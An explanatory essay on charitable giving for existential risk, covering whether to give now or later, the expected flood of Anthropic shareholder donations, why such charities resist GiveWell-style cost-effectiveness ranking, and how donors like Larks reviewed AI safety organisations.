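Money saved to give later might never reach a good charity. From a quick look at foundations and religious orders that were meant to last, Trammell very tentatively estimated that they lose their money or drift from their purpose at a rate of about 0.5% a year. That would reduce a 7% return to about 6.5%. The estimate may be too optimistic, since historians tend to remember the institutions that survived, and Trammell left out family trusts, which have done badly.

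Individuals are much less reliable than institutions with a charter and trustees. If people saving in an ordinary account gave up as fast as pledgers stop recording donations, about half would have stopped within five years, and $6,000 invested at 7% would produce about $4,100 in donations on average. This estimate is rough because people can give without recording it, but for a saver who keeps control of the money, a change in her own priorities is a bigger risk than the stock market. Paying the money into a donor-advised fund would commit it to charity and let her decide later when to donate it.

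Opportunities can also close. Trammell explains that how strongly a high risk of extinction favours giving now depends on whether donors can do anything about it. If cosmic rays had a 1% chance of killing everyone each year and no defence was possible, the danger would reduce the value of waiting by only about one percentage point a year. But if donations can lower the risk, as donors to existential risk charities are betting they can, money is worth more before the danger than after it.

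A pledger who gives $6,000 a year for 35 years gives $210,000 in total. If only the first five years of donations can affect the outcome, that is $30,000, or 14% of the total. The rest arrives after a catastrophe has happened or after other people have solved the problem. Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will match human experts range from the next few years to around 2050, and the amount that arrives in time depends on which forecast is right.

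| Last year in which money can affect the outcome | Given by then, starting in 2027 | Share of $210,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $18,000 | 9% |
| 2031 | $30,000 | 14% |
| 2036 | $60,000 | 29% |
| 2050 | $144,000 | 69% |
| 2061 | $210,000 | 100% |

These cut-off dates are illustrative, and the real decline would probably be gradual. AI might also remain dangerous long after it reaches human level, and the risk of an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war doesn't end on the date forecast for AI. But someone who expects decisive developments by 2031 has a good reason to give more before then. She could give 20% for the next five years, which would double the amount she gives by 2031 to $60,000, and then return to 10%.

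The same forecasts affect whether to invest the money and give later. If a donor keeps this year's $6,000 for ten years at 7%, it grows to about $11,800. Suppose each dollar can do as much good then as now, provided it isn't too late. Waiting is then better if there is more than a 51% chance that the money will still be in time. If she puts the chance at 30%, the $11,800 is worth only about $3,500 given today, and at 90% it is worth about $10,600. Trammell agreed in 2020 that people who expect AI to transform society within a decade should spend now, and thought the answer was ambiguous for anyone who expects it to take longer.

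William MacAskill, who helped found Giving What We Can, now argues that fast AI progress could be a reason for rich donors to wait. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and fellow Forethought researcher Tom Davidson discuss an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems dramatically speed up AI research. They think investments could grow 10 to 100 times if markets are underestimating AI, and that AI workers would let charities expand without struggling to hire. In that case, they think most philanthropic money would do more good during the intelligence explosion than before it. MacAskill worries that this could fail if donors have to learn from real-world experience, which AI cannot speed up.

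According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill's draft suggests that a large donor might give only about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the share should be 30% to 50%. Its main objection is that many future donors already own AI shares, so their wealth would grow as fast as that of a donor who waits. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the money in the field. If she waits until it has grown to $10 billion and other donors are giving $1 trillion a year, she provides only 1%. Manifund also argues that new charities need years to find out what works, and that humans should spend the money while they still have some control over AI.

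Manifund passes donations on to projects and suggests itself as a recipient, so it has an interest in people giving now. Its argument about shares of funding is still good, because a tenfold return is worth little if everyone else gets it too. The disagreement matters less to most pledgers, because MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that someone with $6,000 can find a use for all of it today, while someone with $6 billion would soon run out of good charities.

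### How much money is coming from Anthropic

The largest group of future donors that Manifund has in mind works at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The seven founders, who have pledged 80% of their shares, hold roughly 1.69 billion between them, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, so at the offer price the pledge is worth

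1.69 billion × $83 × 80% ≈ $112 billion.

The founders' pledge was worth about $79 billion at the last private price before the listing. The shares fell below $83 on 24 November and closed at $91.88 three days later, which would put the pledge at about $124 billion. According to an Associated Press report on the news site KSL, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, about twice what Transformer's figures had implied. The pledge is still about 14 times as large.

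The founders' money is only part of what may be donated. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, and about half the staff take part. It has also set aside 5% of its shares for an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

| Source of money | Size | Terms | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | Voluntary and revocable, recipients undecided | Mostly after November 2027 |
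| Staff donations | Unknown | Each employee decides | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match | Depends on staff donations | Paid in a separate class of shares | As staff donate |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at the offer price | Anthropic decides, no lobbying or political gifts | No required yearly payout |

Limits on selling explain most of the delay. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days after doing so before they can sell. Many also cannot give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders must hold most of theirs for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider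 selling fears grow*.

Founders commonly delay giving because they fear losing control of their company, but this reason is weaker at Anthropic. Sataua reports that Anthropic's founders will share a bloc of 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that each can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the bloc votes.

Nobody outside the company knows how much will go to existential risk work. Even if the founders gave it only a tenth of the $112 billion, spread over 20 years, that would be $560 million a year. This is roughly 60 to 150 times the $3.8 million to $9.5 million a year that pledgers give to existential risk charities in the earlier illustration.

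### Should small donors give first?

Kaufman expected this in December 2025 and concluded that he should probably give more than usual that year, even if it meant using his savings. He imagined having $200,000 to give to his favourite charity, which would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If he gives half each year, the charity receives $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If he gives everything now, it receives $1.2 million and then $10 million. Giving the second $100,000 a year earlier increases this year's budget by 9% and reduces next year's by only 1%.

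Kaufman reasoned from his work in biosecurity, where he had learned that programmes take time to expand. A charity that suddenly receives $10 million may not have the staff or plans to use it well. An early donation can help it hire managers and test ideas before the larger sum arrives. Founders Pledge calls such donations "investment-like" because they make more money or people available for good work later. It left them out of its calculation for Mary and thought they could do as well as the stock market or better.

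Trammell's later paper, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), also supports the idea that donors should consider when others will spend. It models a patient funder and an impatient one who both pay for the same public good. In the outcome he focuses on, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient funder pays for everything after it. By the same logic, a small donor who expects Anthropic's money to dominate from 2028 can give before then, however patient she is.

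Kaufman said he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, if its listing took a long time, or if its employees wanted to fund other things. The company listed seven months before June 2027, the median date in the prediction market he cited, but the other two risks remain. Its share price could collapse, and its founders can legally change their minds. Charities that relied on FTX lost that funding when it went bankrupt in 2022. However, Kaufman told Transformer that donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not be clawed back as FTX's grants were, even if the AI boom ended.

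His argument for giving now can hold even if the new money will probably never come. Suppose a dollar does a tenth as much good at a charity with ten times the budget, and a donor who waits a year earns 7%. Giving now is then better if there is more than about a 7% chance that the charity's budget will grow tenfold. If she gives now and the budget stays the same, she loses only a year's return. The case for giving now is less clear if the charity can find good uses for new money as it grows, because an extra dollar would then lose less of its value.

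The money could also arrive slowly. In the United States, donor-advised funds hold more than $300 billion and pay out only about a quarter of it in a typical year, according to Fortune (2026). The billionaires' Giving Pledge is an even less encouraging precedent. A report by the Institute for Policy Studies found that after 15 years the pledge was mostly unfulfilled and most signatories were far richer than when they joined, according to Fortune (2025). Adam Nash, whose company Daffy provides donor-advised funds, expects people who work in AI to give faster because they can already see its effects, though he benefits if they open accounts there.

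A delay makes it less urgent to give in the next few months, but small donations also matter for longer. If most of the money arrives in 2030, a pledger has three more years in which her $6,000 makes a noticeable difference. She could spread her extra giving over those years and use what she learns from one gift to choose the next.

Large funders may increase their giving before her donations arrive. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said in July 2026 that it wanted to spend faster, partly because of expected growth in funding, and it increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion that month. If it does the same for existential risk charities, their budgets will rise before Anthropic's money arrives, and early donations from individuals will count for less. An individual's best opportunities may then be ones that large funders don't see. For this reason, a contributor to GiveWell's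 blog (2016) considered letting a knowledgeable friend choose where to donate.

Much of Anthropic's money could also go to other causes. Amodei once gave part of a $10,000 donation to VillageReach, which improves access to vaccines, and some employees are interested in animal welfare. In January 2026, Amodei wrote about wealth becoming so concentrated that it would "break society", and the Public Benefit Fund may pay people whose jobs AI has affected. If most of the money goes to such causes, the budgets of existential risk charities might double instead of growing tenfold, and donors would have less reason to hurry.

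Kaufman's argument is weakest for groups that Anthropic's donors won't support. According to Transformer, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to receive much of the money. The head of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Other groups may have to turn the money down. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires that its own reviewers have no financial interest in the company. A charity that reviews Anthropic would find it harder to show that it has no such interest if the company's employees paid for much of its work.

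A donor to one of these groups gains nothing by giving before the Anthropic money arrives, although she may still want to give early if she expects AI to advance quickly. Her donations may matter more afterwards. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, warns in *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express) that charities tend to change their programmes to suit whoever has money, which can hurt other causes.

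## Why can existential risk charities not be ranked the way health charities are?

A donor who cares about malaria can look up roughly what a charity achieves with each dollar, because GiveWell publishes its calculations. Nobody can rank existential risk charities in the same way, because most of the numbers in those calculations have no reliable equivalent for existential risk.

### How GiveWell reaches a cost per life saved

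An insecticide-treated bed net costs about $5 to buy and deliver, but saving a life with nets costs thousands of dollars. This is because most children who receive a net would not have died of malaria, some would have had a net anyway, and nets wear out.

The calculation starts from randomised trials, in which researchers give nets to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who received none. *Essential interventions for child health* reports on a review that pooled such trials and found that nets lowered child mortality by 17%, saving about 5.5 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) uses a related result, a 45% drop in malaria cases, and adjusts it for the spread of insecticide resistance among mosquitoes since the trials.

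GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* applies this evidence to a $96 million grant from December 2024, part of which paid for nets in Nigeria. The table shows the main inputs for Nigeria. Each range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of what GiveWell thinks plausible.

| Input | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $20.20 | $15.15 to $25.25 |
| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 14% to 30% |
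| Years of protection per net | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.68% | 0.34% to 1.02% |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 55% | 44% to 66% |

For $1 million, this gives

($1,000,000 ÷ $20.20) × 0.78 × 1.2 × 0.0068 × 0.55 ≈ 170 deaths averted,

or almost $5,900 per death. GiveWell then counts deaths among older children and adults and makes several adjustments, including a 15% reduction for the chance that other funders would have paid. Its final figure is about $4,300 per life saved.

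In May 2026, GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the money will buy 92 million nets but increase the number that reach people by only about 46 million, mainly because the Global Fund, another large funder, will pay to deliver many of them with money it would otherwise have spent on its own nets. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. It estimates that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a range of 5.4 to 20.8. GiveWell funds programmes that are at least 6 times as cost-effective as the benchmark.

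Researchers can also check such predictions afterwards. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that, in Congolese survey data, children born in the year after a net campaign had 16% lower mortality. GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14%. The drop could be due to chance, since the 95% interval includes a small rise, but an earlier analysis of surveys from many countries also found lower child mortality where more households had nets. Eisele and Steketee (2011), in *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs*, concluded that national programmes were achieving what the trials had predicted.

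GiveWell does not take its own estimates literally, even though it has 15 people working on malaria who together do more than 20,000 hours of research a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for existential risk work, spends around an hour on each grant, according to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026). Sempere, a forecaster, wrote this analysis for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before publishing it. More hours would probably improve the fund's decisions but would not supply the missing numbers.

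### Which numbers are missing

An existential risk charity's accounts show what it spends on each paper, fellow or policy briefing. This corresponds to the $20.20 in the table, but equivalents for the other four inputs are much harder to find. Surveys and death records give a rough malaria death rate, whereas nobody has observed an existential catastrophe. GiveWell can estimate how many children would sleep under a net without a campaign, but nobody can check whether someone else would otherwise have written the same paper. It is also unclear how long research on today's AI systems will stay useful, and no trial has measured how much a paper or briefing lowers the risk.

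The cost of an activity is, by itself, a poor guide to how much good a donation does. GiveWell (2021) describes two grants made in 2020 to the same charity for malaria medicine. Treating a child cost $8 in Chad and $6 in Burkina Faso, but saving a life cost $8,000 in Chad and $2,000 in Burkina Faso. A donor who knew only the cost per child would have thought Burkina Faso slightly better, when it was four times better. Donors to existential risk charities know only what activities cost, and have no equivalent of the cost per life saved.

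### How many worlds would a trial need?

Suppose a charity lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from 10.00% to 9.99%. This is a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. To detect it in a trial, researchers would need many independent copies of the world, half with the charity and half without. The standard formula for the number of worlds in each half is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

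Here p₁ is the chance of catastrophe without the charity and p₂ is the chance with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. Putting in 0.1000 and 0.0999 gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0899) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 141 million.

About 14.1 million of those 141 million worlds would end in catastrophe without the charity, and about 14,000 fewer would with it. Two groups this large would typically differ by around 5,000 catastrophes through chance alone, so a much smaller trial would probably miss the charity's effect.

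For comparison, the pooled net trials imply that nets reduce yearly deaths from about 32 to 26.5 per 1,000 children. By the same formula, a trial would need about 15,000 children in each group. Trials that assign nets to whole villages need more children, but researchers can find enough villages.

Suppose a charity raises humanity's chance of surviving the century from 90.00% to 90.01%. Donors will see only one outcome, and if humanity survives, that would be almost no evidence that the charity worked, because survival was almost as likely without it.

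Sempere considers running trials on intermediate outcomes instead, such as whether a government passes a law that should reduce the risk. Most existential risk projects offer too small a sample for this, although a fellowship could combine several years of applicants. Even a successful trial would not show how much the law or the fellowship lowers the risk.

### Multiplying five guesses

Donors can instead estimate the size of the risk and each step of the charity's theory of change, and multiply:

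reduction in risk = R × S × W × U × C

R is the total existential risk, and S is the share of it that comes from the problem the charity works on. W is the chance that the work succeeds, and U is the chance that people use the result. C is the charity's counterfactual share of the result.

Imagine a charity that is developing a test for deception in AI systems. Suppose the total risk is 10% and undetected deception accounts for a tenth of it. The test has a 20% chance of working, AI companies have a 25% chance of adopting it if it does, and a fifth of the achievement would not have happened without the charity. If a working test removes the problem completely, the charity lowers existential risk by

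0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0001,

or one basis point. If it spends $60 million in total, a $6,000 donation accounts on average for a reduction of 10⁻⁸, the same figure that Bostrom assumed. But these inputs are invented, and a reasonable person could defend very different ones.

Suppose each of the five inputs could be three times too high or too low. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. The true reduction could then be anywhere from about 0.00004% to 2.4%, a range of almost 60,000 to one.

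Some estimates would usually be too high and others too low, so their errors would partly cancel. If the five errors are independent and each factor of three covers 90% of the plausible values, the combined 90% range is a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in either direction. That still leaves a range of 0.0009% to 0.12%. But the errors are probably not independent. Someone who thinks deception is a large part of the risk may also be too optimistic about the test, especially if they work at the charity.

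### Published estimates

Real estimates have inputs that are uncertain by much more than a factor of three. Sempere starts with the AI safety field as a whole, because an individual researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe is too small to imagine easily. He guesses that the field has lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. It has 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years so far. Dividing total cost by total risk reduction gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

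The guess about how much the field has achieved widens this range most, because its upper end is 200 times its lower end. Sempere thought anything less than 0.01% would be implausibly small and 5% was definitely too much, and settled on 2% as a reasonable maximum. SoGive suspected that the field had achieved more, with fewer people and shorter careers, which would make each basis point cheaper, but also thought that each person might cost more.

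The same simulation gives three very different averages, any of which could be accurately quoted in a headline. The median cost is $27 million per basis point, while the mean is $94 billion because the cost becomes enormous in the few simulated cases where the field achieves almost nothing. Averaging the risk reduced per million dollars instead gives the equivalent of about $7.4 million per basis point. A donor with a fixed budget who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should use this last average.

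Other estimates differ even more. In 2021, an Effective Altruism Forum user asked how much people would pay to avert a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe, and Sempere collected some of the answers and other figures. They include estimates from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that in 2023 released a model for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

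| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's ambitious threshold | About $5.4 million | All the field's money, assumed to be $3 billion to $15 billion, removes all the risk |
| Sempere's AI safety estimate | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | A guess at what the whole field has achieved |
| Forum respondent | $100 million to $1 billion | Gut feeling about a pool of grants |
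| Rethink Priorities' default settings | About $130 million to $330 million | A hypothetical project that costs $8 billion to $20 billion and lowers the risk by 0.6% |
| Sempere's maximum | About $3 billion | Up to 100 million people work for decades to remove a certain catastrophe |
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | A price at which the work would still beat global health |

Some of these figures are estimates of what a reduction costs, and others are estimates of what it would be worth paying. Sempere explains the difference with headphones. A good pair improves his mood and productivity so much that he values it at $6,000 or more, but paying that much would be a mistake because he can buy an excellent pair for less than $500. Similarly, a charity that lowers the risk for $10 billion per basis point might be worth funding if it were the only option, but not if another charity can do it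 for $50 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also estimates what reducing the risk is worth. If people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios Jones considers, even if future generations count for nothing. The result depends on how effective the spending is, which Jones has to assume, so it gives a donor little help in choosing a charity.

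Estimates of what reducing extinction risk is worth can help a donor choose between existential risk and malaria. Lowering the risk by one basis point saves, in expectation, 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Saving that many people with bed nets, at $4,300 per life, would cost about $3.4 billion. Counting years of life rather than lives makes the comparison a little less favourable to existential risk work. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that the average living person has about 32 years left, roughly half of what a young child might have. A donor who cares only about people alive now should therefore prefer existential risk work if she can find a charity that lowers the risk for less than very roughly $1.7 billion per basis point. Sempere's median of $27 million is far below that, so nets would be better only if his guess about the field's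 achievements were much too high. It could be, because nobody has measured any part of it.

### What drives the Rethink Priorities model

Rethink Priorities wanted its model to show how assumptions create uncertainty about the result. Users choose a range of values for each input, and the model draws 150,000 combinations at random. In most of the simulated futures the project makes no difference, but it can also prevent a catastrophe or cause one.

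By default, the model covers only the next thousand years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. If users allow a longer future, the result depends most on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. How good each life is hardly affects the result by comparison. A civilisation that expands at a constant speed in every direction fills a sphere, so doubling the speed gives it eight times as much space. If each part of that space supports the same population, surviving ten times as long allows about 10,000 times as many years of life.

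Rethink Priorities found that existential risk projects had the highest expected value in the long run, but the estimate could switch between positive and negative from one run of the model to the next, and it stabilized only after billions of simulated futures. As a simplified example, suppose a project prevents extinction in three futures out of every million and causes it in one. In a run of 150,000 futures, the project will most likely prevent as many extinctions as it causes, usually none. In about one run in eleven, it will cause more than it prevents and so look harmful. In a billion futures, it would prevent about 3,000 extinctions and cause about 1,000, which makes it clear that the project is good.

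More computing power solves that problem but cannot correct the inputs. Rethink Priorities draws each input separately, although some may be connected. If projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly, the projects' expected value could become massively negative.

### Not knowing whether the work helps or harms

A project that might backfire is a serious problem for any ranking. Sempere is unsure whether the AI safety field has done more good than harm, because its warnings may have encouraged people to build powerful AI. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when someone cannot tell whether an action's overall effect is good or bad.

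Suppose a charity will either lower the risk by one basis point or raise it by the same amount. If it has a 60% chance of helping, the expected reduction is 0.2 basis points. At 50% the expected effect is zero, and at 45% the charity is expected to raise the risk by 0.1 basis points. A donor with no good reason to choose 60% over 45% cannot tell whether the charity should be expected to lower the risk or raise it.

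She could choose work that seems unlikely to do harm. Sempere's example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, though he notes that even this could draw attention to AI's power. She could also accept some chance of harm and lower her estimate to account for it, but she would need to know roughly how large that chance is.

Bed nets also have effects that nobody can predict. A child who survives malaria may have descendants who make a catastrophe more or less likely, so donors who judge everything by its effect on the distant future may be unable to tell whether nets do good overall either. But saving the child is good whatever happens later, and GiveWell can rank charities by how many children they save. Some biosecurity work has a similar benefit because it helps stop ordinary outbreaks. Research on how to control a future AI system may have no such benefit if the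 system never arrives.

### Learning from rare successes

An existential risk charity's past results are of limited use for judging it, because a few projects may account for most of the good in this field, and a strong charity can go for years without such a project. Sempere thinks the Long-Term Future Fund's grants could easily be worth 100 times as much in one year as in another.

Suppose one charity has a 2% chance of a major success with each project, and another has a 1% chance. After 20 projects, the better charity has a 67% chance of having had no major success, and the worse one has an 82% chance. If a donor initially thinks a charity is equally likely to be either one, then seeing it complete 20 projects without a major success should lower her probability that it is the better one only from 50% to 45%. She would need to see hundreds of projects to tell them apart with confidence,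 and by then the staff and the problems they work on would probably have changed.

Success can mislead a donor too. The worse charity has an 18% chance of at least one major success in 20 projects, and if it has one, donors are more likely to hear about it than about a better charity that was unlucky. Successes may also be hard to recognise, because a catastrophe that someone prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen.

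### When charities aim for the proxy

Donors cannot observe the outcome, so they often count papers, meetings with officials or people trained. Sempere recommends estimating these intermediate results, but points out that comparing a paper with a meeting also requires judging how much each lowers the risk. He is more critical of scoring charities on a checklist, because a charity with twice the score is not necessarily twice as valuable.

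Proxies also tend to get worse when money depends on them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a charity publishes ten papers a year, two of which are useful to people who build AI systems. A funder notices that good charities publish a lot and starts paying per paper. The charity then divides its findings into 20 shorter papers and has less time for the difficult project that might have produced a third useful one. Its paper count has doubled, but its effect on the risk is the same or smaller. This can happen without dishonesty, since a charity that refused to divide its papers would receive less money.

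The number of nets delivered is also a proxy, and a charity could inflate it by leaving nets in a warehouse. But funders can check what happens to the nets afterwards. GiveWell expects about $9 million of its Congo grant to pay for surveys of whether nets reach households, hang properly over beds and stay usable. Health researchers can then compare death rates. A funder who suspects that an AI safety charity's papers are worthless can ask an expert to read them, but the expert's opinion is also a proxy.

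### Are rough numbers better than none?

One argument for estimating anyway is that donors cannot avoid doing so implicitly. Someone who gives to an AI safety charity instead of buying nets acts as if the charity lowers the risk cheaply enough to do more good with the money. Sempere points out that grantmakers who use intuition also have a standard for what to fund, but nobody else can see it. When he wrote down his inputs, SoGive could say which ones it doubted. If two donors who disagree about the imaginary deception test wrote down their estimates, they might find that only one of them expects companies to adopt it, and they could then ask the companies.

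Donors can also use rough numbers to rule out bad options. Sempere would enthusiastically fund a project that lowered the risk for less than about $5 million per basis point and reject one that cost more than about $3 billion per basis point. The lower threshold depends on how much money the field has, so it is probably out of date. If Anthropic's founders gave a tenth of their $112 billion pledge to existential risk, that alone would exceed the $9 billion in the middle of the range he assumed.

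The main objection is that a calculation can make a guess look like knowledge. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people using its own model may enter a somewhat arbitrary range for an input they are truly ignorant about, and then feel that they have accounted for their ignorance. Choosing the charity with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose ten charities are equally good and a donor's estimate for each has the twelvefold margin of error from the earlier example. The charity she ranks first will typically look about ten times as good as it is, because it is the one she overestimated most.

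Another objection is that whoever assumes the largest future wins the argument. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that humanity survives for a billion years. If there were a 10% risk of extinction every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that is about 10¹⁰ lives, a million times fewer. Rethink Priorities found that including the possibility of fast expansion into space, almost no matter how unlikely, gives existential risk work an extremely high expected value.

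Some researchers dispute the large numbers directly. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo expects the effects of a donation to fade over time, as they seem to for health programmes, and approves of the model's thousand-year limit. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) find that preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective in standard models of population growth, even when future generations are given the same weight as people alive today.

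These objections are strong when someone uses an estimate to compare existential risk with malaria, or to rank two charities whose results differ by a factor of three. They matter less when a donor chooses between two charities that both try to prevent extinction, because the size of the future multiplies both estimates equally and so cannot change which is higher. If both charities work on the same problem, R and S are the same for both, and the donor has to judge only W, U and C. If one works on AI and the other on pandemics, she also has to decide which catastrophe is more likely, and experts disagree about that too.

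## How do individual donors compare organisations?

Most donors choose privately, but a few publish their reasoning. This section follows three of them: an investment professional who writes as Larks, the researcher Michael Dickens, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Larks preferred technical research and thought campaigning to the general public probably did more harm than good, whereas Dickens gives to campaigners. Both worry mainly about AI and ask similar questions about organisations, so readers can see where their reasoning differs.

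### How Larks reviewed the field

At the end of each year from 2016 to 2021, Larks reviewed the organisations working on AI safety. He listed the papers each one had produced in the previous twelve months, read many of them and judged how much they helped. He then compared the work with each organisation's budget, checked its financial reserves, and decided where to give. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* points out that drawing conclusions about where to donate is much harder than summarising a year of research.

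Larks compared his role to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies' results and helps investors decide which shares to buy. The comparison explains his preference for published work over reputation, but he recognised its limit in his first review. An analyst can look at profits, and will eventually see any mistake about a company in its share price. Larks had no such measure against which to test his judgement of a paper.

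He asked how much a paper added to what people knew, and whether someone with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. In 2016 he was especially impressed by a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. He thought nobody else would have produced such work. He was more confident that research at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford, would turn out to be useful. He wrote that MIRI's might not be useful if the way to build powerful AI was simply to add layers to a neural network. He still gave MIRI somewhat more, because its work was harder to replace.

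AI has since advanced largely through bigger neural networks, so in hindsight his doubt about MIRI's mathematics looks better than his decision to favour MIRI. But one disappointing result doesn't show that unusual research was a bad bet.

Larks used reserves to judge how urgently an organisation needed money. In 2021, for example, AI Safety Support had about $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000 the next year, so it could operate for about 0.7 years without raising more. He was sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months of spending in the bank, since money in reserve goes unused and a charity that doesn't need donors can ignore them.

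Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied that experienced people with families and mortgages may not join an organisation that could run out of money in a year. Another reader argued that low reserves push charities toward work that looks impressive quickly. Baum stood to benefit if donors accepted larger reserves, but both objections seem right. A charity with low reserves needs money soon, but it won't necessarily use that money well.

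### Where Larks gave

Larks published his decisions in a simple letter cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. The table covers four of the six years.

| Year | Where he gave | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, with a smaller gift to GCRI | MIRI's work was hard to replace, and FHI's was more likely to be useful |
| 2017 | MIRI and GCRI, with a much smaller gift to AI Impacts | GCRI produced a lot on a very small budget |
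| 2018 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI and GCRI | The Center's work was good and plentiful, and MIRI had stopped publishing most of its own |
| 2021 | The Long-Term Future Fund | Many of the best groups were companies, well funded or too secretive to judge |

GCRI did well in Larks's comparison because he divided output by cost. GCRI spent about $117,000 in 2017, while MIRI spent about $1.9 million, 16 times as much. In 2018 he compared GCRI with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which also covers several risks and mainly writes about strategy. He wasn't sure that GCRI had produced less in total, even though its budget was far smaller.

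These comparisons use average output per dollar, but a donor needs to know how much an additional dollar would produce. Larks thought very small groups often become less efficient as they grow, because they depend on founders who work for little pay and have almost nobody to coordinate with. If GCRI had received MIRI's budget, it probably would not have produced 16 times as many papers.

He also planned to pay individual researchers after they had done good work, with no application process. This would let a donor judge finished research instead of a proposal. But it helps only people who can afford to work for months without knowing whether anyone will pay them.

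In 2018 Larks wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had weighed each group's output subjectively. By 2021 he was also asking each organisation which other group it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer. Some organisations may have named the fund because they hoped for a grant from it, but Larks thought each one's share of any extra money would be too small to explain the result.

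### Secret research and friendly reviewers

MIRI announced in late 2018 that it would keep most of its results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them, because it worried that some safety research could also help people build dangerous AI. Larks found this hard to deal with. Donors who fund anyone claiming to have important secrets will attract charlatans, but if they refuse, researchers may publish dangerous ideas to get money. An organisation might also publish nothing because it has found nothing.

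One longtime MIRI donor thought a few large donors could read its secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. He saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this, so he stopped giving. MIRI also had large reserves and one of the biggest budgets in the field, so it could manage without him. The decision would have been harder with a small group that had equally good reasons for secrecy.

Friendships can also bias comparisons, because the people who understand this research best often know the people who do it. In his first review, Larks criticised a report on MIRI by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report's disclosures described shared houses and relationships between the two organisations' social circles. He disclosed his own links each year. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had applied for a job at FHI and had friends at many of the groups. In 2017 he wrote that he had no friends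 at GCRI, and that readers worried about bias should therefore rate it more highly than he did.

By 2021 he had many conflicts of interest, and another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing all of them individually. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict with any organisation he reviewed, and that his own donation was not a recommendation. This was honest, but readers could not correct for any particular bias. They could still use his summaries of the papers, which they could check for themselves.

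### What followed the reviews

The 2021 review was Larks's last. He didn't say in it that he was stopping, but he described most of the likely reasons. The field had grown while his free time had shrunk, and he was spending more of that time collecting information and less analysing it. He thought he would need a research assistant to continue. He also had more conflicts of interest, and more of the best research was happening inside companies that didn't need donations.

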